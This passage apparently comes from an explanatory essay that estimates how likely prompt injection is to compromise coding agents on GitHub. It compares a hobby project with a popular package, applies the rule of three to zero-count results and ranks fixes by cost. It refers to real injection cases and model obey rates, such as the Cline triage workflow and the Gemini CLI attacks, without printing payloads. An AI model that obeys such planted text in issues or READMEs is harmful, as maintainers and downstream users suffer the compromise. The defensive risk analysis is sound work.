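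### A hobby project and a widely used package

Attackers can choose a particular package, prepare for it, and pick when to attack. Cline's triage workflow existed for only about seven weeks, and a stranger tried to exploit it in the sixth.

Ana's recipe converter and a package with millions of users might run the same agent, but their risks are very different. In this comparison, both agents have Opus 4.5's low success rate, the last two factors stay at 50% each, and the numbers of items are assumed.

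| | Ana's converter | Widely used package |
|---|---|---|
| Items from outsiders that the agent reads in a year | 40 | 10,000 |
| Hostile items expected at GitHub's average rate | 0.000012 | 0.003 |
| Yearly chance of compromise at that rate | 1 in 110 million | 1 in 440,000 |

This estimate is reasonable for Ana. Even if her agent followed the instructions in 84.1% of hostile texts, her yearly risk would be only about one in 400,000. She has more reason to worry about the packages she installs. An injection attack on one of their maintainers could reach her computer without any hostile text reaching her agent, which is how Cline's users received OpenClaw.

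The estimate is nearly worthless for the package. At GitHub's average rate, a project that receives 10,000 items a year would see one attack every 330 years. Gemini CLI's repository received four attacks in less than six months, and its rate per item was more than a thousand times the average. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the period begins and ends with an attack and Gemini CLI stands out because it had several, but neither bias is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

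A better estimate for the package starts with the chance that somebody seriously tries to attack it, assumed here to be 50% a year. A determined attacker will try more than one text, so the estimate should use the success rate for repeated attempts, which Anthropic put at 10% within 200 attempts for the same model in the same setting. With the last two factors unchanged, the yearly risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about one in 80. That is more than 5,000 times the estimate based on the average. If the chance of a serious attempt were only 1%, the risk would be one in 4,000, still about a hundred times the estimate based on the average.

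The average remains useful to anyone responsible for many projects. GitHub could use it to predict how many hostile items will reach its filters, and a model developer to estimate how many reports it will receive.

Small projects can also be attacked deliberately. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still existed when Nakibly and Babo checked, six had more than 10,000 stars and 12 had fewer than ten. Some of the small ones belonged to the account that planted requests for stars and follows in its own repositories. Others were personal projects whose owners used coding agents, like the Discord game whose player asked for a million points. Attackers may want something from a small project that its owner would not think to protect.

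### What a count of zero can show

Several of the findings about coding agents are zeros, and including a zero in the product would make the whole estimate zero. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug causes no serious side effects in a study. They use the rule of three: if an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If an event has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

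Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed none of the 43 attacks from GitHub, so the upper bound on how often it obeys such attacks is 3/43, or 7%. But the trials weren't fully independent, since 11 of them used the same request from the same account. Counting those 11 as one trial leaves 33 and raises the bound to 9%. Using 9% in the GitHub example gives about 0.7 compromises a year, so these trials don't show that the risk is close to zero.

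The true rate could be far below the upper bound. A model that followed one such text in a million would almost certainly also have scored zero out of 43. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that treating such a bound as a best guess can make side effects that nobody observed look more frequent than they are.

The rule also weakens one of the GitHub study's conclusions. Nakibly and Babo found no attacks in the READMEs of 250,000 new repositories and concluded that attackers don't operate there. That result only puts an upper bound of 12 attacks per million READMEs on the rate. Among popular repositories, they had found four in two million, or two per million. At that rate, 250,000 READMEs would contain 0.5 attacks on average, and a search would find none about 61% of the time. New repositories could therefore be as risky as popular ones, or several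 times riskier.

All of this assumes that the search would find an attack if there were one. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary, which is much stronger evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. Veterinary researchers allow for missed cases when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. A formula reviewed in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives the chance of finding at least one case as 1 − (1 − p × Se)^n, where Se is the share of true cases that the test detects. The upper bound on p then becomes about 3/(n × Se).

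Suppose a company runs coding agents on 1,000 projects for a year and learns of no compromise:

| Share of compromises the company would notice (assumed) | Upper bound on the yearly risk per project |
|---|---|
| All | 0.3% |
| One in ten | 3% |
| One in a hundred | 30% |

A company that keeps no record of what its agents read and did probably falls in the lower half of this table. Better logs alone would lower the bound.

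Clustering loosens the bound further. Cattle in one herd tend to be infected together, so 1,000 healthy animals from a single farm are weak evidence about a whole country. The same is true of 1,000 projects that use the same model and configuration. Meletis and colleagues also describe testing where infection is most likely, which yields more information for the same effort. For coding agents, that would mean examining the agents that sort strangers' issues on prominent projects before random repositories.

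### Whether to fix a flaw, and what to fix first

A demonstration can be enough for a project to decide whether to fix a flaw. A project with limited time also has to decide which problems to deal with first, and that requires some idea of how often attacks happen.

A flaw is worth fixing if the fix costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose the package's maintainer can remove the triage agent's access to the publishing token in an hour, at a cost of $100, and a malicious release would cost the project and its users $1 million. At a yearly risk of one in 80, the expected loss is $12,500 a year. If the true risk were a hundred times lower, the expected loss would be $125 a year, which is still more than the cost of the fix. The maintainer can therefore justify the fix by knowing that this attack can work, without knowing how common such attacks are.

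Several of the measures that Nakibly and Babo recommend require similarly little effort. An agent that labels issues doesn't need a token that can change code, and a job that outsiders can start doesn't need the project's secrets. They also advise against letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate, since an outsider's text can influence the verdict.

The case for fixing is even stronger for vendors, because one change protects every customer. Allodi and Massacci make a similar exception when the stakes are high. They doubt that ordinary internet users should worry about every flaw with public attack code, but note that any such code is a problem at a nuclear power plant.

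Some fixes cost much more. If the maintainer stops using an agent for new issues, somebody has to sort them by hand every week. That might be worthwhile if expected losses are $12,500 a year, but it clearly isn't if they are $125, so the decision to make this fix depends on how often attacks happen.

The estimate always matters when a project has to rank threats. Suppose the maintainer has made the one-hour fix, which cut the risk from injection by 90%, and now has a free day. Another day's work on the agent would halve the remaining risk and save about $625 a year in expected losses. Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance that phishing or malware steals the maintainer's own publishing token, with the same $1 million loss, and that a day spent setting up hardware security keys would halve that chance. The keys would save $10,000 a year. Injection would have to be 16 times as frequent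 as assumed for the day's work on the agent to save as much.

Severity scores are a poor substitute for this comparison. Allodi and Massacci estimate that using the CVSS score alone to decide what to patch reduces risk by only about 3%. Yet according to Jacobs and colleagues, the payment card industry's standard required companies to fix every flaw with a score above 4.0. Such a rule leaves a company with hundreds of flaws to fix and no order in which to fix them.

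EPSS estimates frequency, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that it doesn't account for the damage an attack would do or the defences at a particular site. A Cursor flaw with an EPSS score of 1% has the same score for Ana and the package's maintainer, so each of them has to work out what an attacker could reach through the agent and how much damage its loss would do.
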